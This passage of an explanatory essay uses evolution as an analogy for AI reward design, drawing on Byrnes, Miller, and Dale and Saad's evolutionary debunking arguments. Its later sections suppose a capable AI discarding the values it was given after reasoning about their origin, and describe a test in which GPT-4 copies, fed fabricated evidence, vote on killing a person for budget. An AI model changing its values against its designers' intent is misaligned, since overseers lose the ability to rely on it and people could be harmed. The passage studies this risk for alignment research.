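Byrnes suggests replacing evolution in the analogy with an intelligent designer called "Ev", who sets up the first humans and then goes away for 100,000 years. Ev has a designer's advantages at the start but not afterward. Someone would be in a similar position if they carefully inspected an evolved reward function and then let an agent learn unsupervised for a long time.

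### Miller's proposal to learn from genes and brains

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist who helped create the simulated underwater feeders of 1991, proposes that AI researchers study how animals' brains came to serve the reproduction of their genes. He compares genes to future humans and brains to future AI systems, because in each case something slow and limited depends on something much more capable. He illustrates the problem mainly with Ackley and Littman's evolving evaluation networks.

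In Miller's account, animals succeed without any general measure of fitness in their heads. They have separate, often conflicting motivations related to food, mates, predators, disease and offspring. He attributes this to the signs of future fitness being too unreliable and arriving too late to learn from, and doubts that a lack of brainpower is the reason. An animal choosing a mate, for example, can't wait to see how many grandchildren result, and many invertebrates die before they see their young. Mutations could also disrupt a single measure, other animals could manipulate it, and the animal itself could find ways to trigger it without the benefit.

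He therefore advises against looking for one master objective for AI. Protecting a system from cyberattacks, sharing energy with humans and looking after children are different problems, and he thinks they probably need different solutions, as different problems did in animals. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* similarly proposes using evolutionary psychology to define the human values that AI systems learn.

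Byrnes agrees that human rewards are complicated, but replies that an animal still has to do one thing at a time, so something has to weigh its motives against one another. He also doesn't accept Miller's argument that the huge number of failures in evolution shows how hard the problem is, because evolution solves every problem by trial and error, including ones an engineer would find easy. Miller's warning about survivorship is harder to dismiss. The animals alive today descend from the lines whose rewards worked, and nearly all the others left no trace. A designer with a few thousand candidates, or only one chance, can't rely on the same process.

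### When the standard itself is in doubt

Even if human values matched fitness perfectly, that would not show that they are good values. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines this problem. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. *Evolutionary debunking arguments* apply this reasoning to values. If we hold a value because it helped our ancestors reproduce, and reproduction has no connection with moral truth, then holding the value is not evidence that it is correct.

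Some philosophers apply the argument to all moral values, while others limit it to particular ones, such as the desire for retribution or the belief that humans matter more than other animals. The argument is very controversial, and critics say it would undermine too many other beliefs. It is also less of a threat to anyone who thinks moral truth depends on human attitudes.

Dale and Saad identify three consequences for AI alignment. First, the most ambitious version of the debunking argument would leave no known values to align an AI with. Second, more modest versions would restrict which values designers could choose. If people dismiss the interests of digital minds only because of an inherited bias toward their own group, for example, designers might have to exclude that preference. Third, a capable AI might encounter such an argument after its release and change its values in response.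 Hiding the argument is unlikely to work, because the AI could find or reconstruct it. Training the AI to accept good debunking arguments could also go wrong, because a system that learned to reject prejudice against other species might go on to reject loyalty to friends and family.

This worry applies directly to an agent that has an evolved reward function and could reason about its own origins. It could work out that it has its values because they scored well on someone's fitness measure, and ask why it should keep them.

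Dale and Saad think an AI should err toward changing its values too little, because a mistaken change in a powerful system could be catastrophic, while people can correct a missed improvement later. They suggest a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which acts only when most or all members agree. In their example, three copies of GPT-4 play a utilitarian, a believer in moral duties and a defender of common sense. The copies receive fabricated evidence that evolution explains why humans consider early death bad, then vote on whether to kill a person for a slightly larger budget. The design passes if at least one copy votes no.

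Dale and Saad describe this test but report no results. A parliament is also a poor fit for tasks like driving on a highway, where doing nothing is dangerous. Three copies of one model share most of their training, so an argument that misleads one of them may well mislead all three.
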